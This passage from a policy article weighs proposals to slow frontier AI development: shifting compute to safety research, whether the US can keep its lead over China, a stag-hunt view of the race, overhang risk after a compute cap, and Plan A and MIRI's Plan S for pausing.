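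In the main comparison, customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff. If the shares stayed constant, this would raise the safety share from 5% to nearly 15%. Gan finds that the company should do more of the extra safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. On that schedule, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk at full speed is lower. In both cases, $H$ falls by just under half.

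Whether to take computing power from customers depends partly on what happens after the takeoff. If the company can then use its research computers to serve customers, they benefit from finishing early, and taking computing power from them now does less harm overall. If it can't, customers lose little from a delay, and computing power should be taken from capability research too. The break-even point is reached when customers receive 63.5% of the computing power after the takeoff.

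The answer also changes if the company spends more than about 64% of its computing power on research. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the company would lose less by taking computing power for safety from capability research.

These probabilities follow from assumptions and aren't forecasts. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% "for the sake of example" and guessed that strong safety rules could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that time spent on safety research greatly reduces the danger. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, and its only representation of rivals is a rule that no milestone can be delayed by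 more than 12 months. Its results are more useful for comparing ways to fund safety than for estimating the risk.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Opponents of slowing down usually have China in mind as the rival. In late November 2026, Amodei said that US companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News.

How long that lead would last depends on how fast China moves. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and slows to 60% of its full speed, while China advances at the original American speed. The lead shrinks by 0.4 months every month and disappears in about 22 months. If China also slowed, to 80%, the lead would last 45 months. The AI Futures Project expects China to slow somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

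Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind China because its main advantage is computing power. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the company's advantage could make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, the company could slow to just over half its full speed and still keep up.

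If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still use its computing power to run roughly nine times as many AI workers as China, including systems that defend against cyberattacks. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their weights and methods. Parrack argues that without that protection, a lead is nearly worthless because China could steal much of it overnight.

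Recent history doesn't fit the speed estimate very well. If American companies did research almost twice as fast, their lead should keep growing, but by Amodei's account it rarely exceeds a year. Chinese companies may be keeping up by copying, in which case better security would protect the lead more than extra speed. The speed advantage may also be only beginning, since Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research.

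Parrack lists three objections to the argument:

- **China might pool its computing power when US companies can't.** If five US companies shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. By Parrack's estimate of how computing power affects speed, its research would be about 1.35 times as fast.
- **Export controls might fail.** China could then buy the chips it lacks. Amodei would combine slower development with stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would restrict China's remote use of data centres, according to InfoQ.
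- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** It could misjudge how close China was, or find that it couldn't speed up again in time.

The risk of accidentally losing the lead matters most to people who think giving up any of it is dangerous. If AI began improving itself ten times as fast as today, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current pace. The leading country might gain a military advantage that its rival could never overcome. But overseers would also have the least time to catch mistakes in those months, and a country that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from being first.

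Carlsmith argues that a race between countries isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines a country that expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose its government values human survival at 1 if the country leads, 0.5 if its rival leads, and 0.75 if neither rushes, and values extinction at 0.

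If the rival holds back, holding back too is worth $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$, while rushing is worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, while rushing too is worth 0.35, assuming each side is equally likely to win. The best choice is therefore to do whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this situation a *stag hunt*.

With these values, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 46% chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections, or a visible sacrifice by the rival, could change its decision. But a government that saw almost no value in a world led by its rival, or didn't believe in the risk of extinction, would rush regardless.

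### Could progress return in a jump?

Some people worry that a limit would only postpone progress, which would then come in a sudden jump. Suppose a rule holds the largest training runs at $10^{27}$ operations for two years, while the available computing power doubles every six months. When the rule ends, companies could immediately train models with 16 times as many operations. This unused capacity for rapid progress is called an *overhang*.

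AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit leads to a jump only if it ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and only if companies can then catch up to roughly where they would have been without the limit.

Catching up could be difficult. Companies learn from each large training run how to do the next, so going straight to a run 16 times larger would probably work less well than increasing the size in stages. Companies that progress more slowly also earn less revenue, attract less investment and fewer researchers, and have weaker AI tools.

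A company that can catch up quickly after a pause loses little of its lead but is more likely to make a sudden jump in capabilities, while one that can only resume at its old speed loses the full length of the pause but makes no jump. Critics therefore can't count both the full loss of lead and the full risk of a jump against pausing. The estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days suggests that catching up is fairly easy when pretraining stops but research continues.

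Governments can reduce the danger by ending a limit gradually. In the example, they could let the ceiling double every three months instead of removing it. The ceiling would then take two years to catch up with the available computing power, and overseers could examine a series of smaller steps. AI Impacts adds that a jump would do the most harm when AI systems are close to dangerous capabilities.

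### The case for stopping

Other critics think these limits would gain far too little time. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China. If he is right, a limit that only the US adopted would not be enough.

The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Such evidence could change a rival's choice in a stag hunt. If talks failed because China's government was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

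The group suggests two agreements. Its own Plan A would slow frontier development internationally as part of a wider set of policies. Plan S comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under Plan S, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and research that could lead to superintelligence, and tracked AI chips to check compliance. Dean and Larsen would use the year gained from their 15% compute cap to put one of these plans into effect.

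Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His concern about authoritarian states is a stronger objection to a pause by the United States alone than to one that China joins. There is little evidence about whether China would join. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would be a much smaller commitment for either country than letting inspectors into its data centres.

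The disagreement about whether people can build AI safely is harder to resolve. Lifland doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the risks are manageable but doesn't really argue for it. If safety research needs one more year, the United States might be able to use its current lead to slow down alone for that long, but ten years would require an agreement that includes China.

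Carlsmith takes a position between them. He wants governments to build the ability to slow down, and argues that anyone who rejects restraint even where human survival requires it is in effect planning to die. But he worries that enforcing an international limit could concentrate power, and that a poor agreement could give authoritarian governments an advantage. A ban on nearly all AI development could also stop the safety research it was meant to make time for. He opposes giving up technical safety work to campaign for restraint.

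### What politicians may do anyway

Governments may act before these disputes are settled. Leicht expects the speed of AI progress to alarm politicians eventually, and thinks Congress or the president might then restrict AI development without waiting for a deal with China. He believes the US lead is large enough that competition with China no longer decides the debate in Washington.

If nobody has prepared a workable plan by then, he expects blunt measures, such as shutting down a lab or banning new models. He also thinks a full pause would be a mistake, because the country might have to resume later from a worse position. He would combine limits on computing power, safety requirements and limits on the speed of progress, introducing them in sequence.

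Leicht argues that even people who want rapid progress have a reason to support a moderate limit. Their worst outcome is a government takeover of the industry, which becomes more likely if AI advances too fast for politicians to cope. Some of them already favour much the same shift in computing power that a compute cap would require. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, and Sacks has also argued for spending more of it on products. Sacks objected to Anthropic's draft legislation mainly because of its audits and other fixed costs for small companies, so a simple cap that applied only to the largest developers might meet less resistance.
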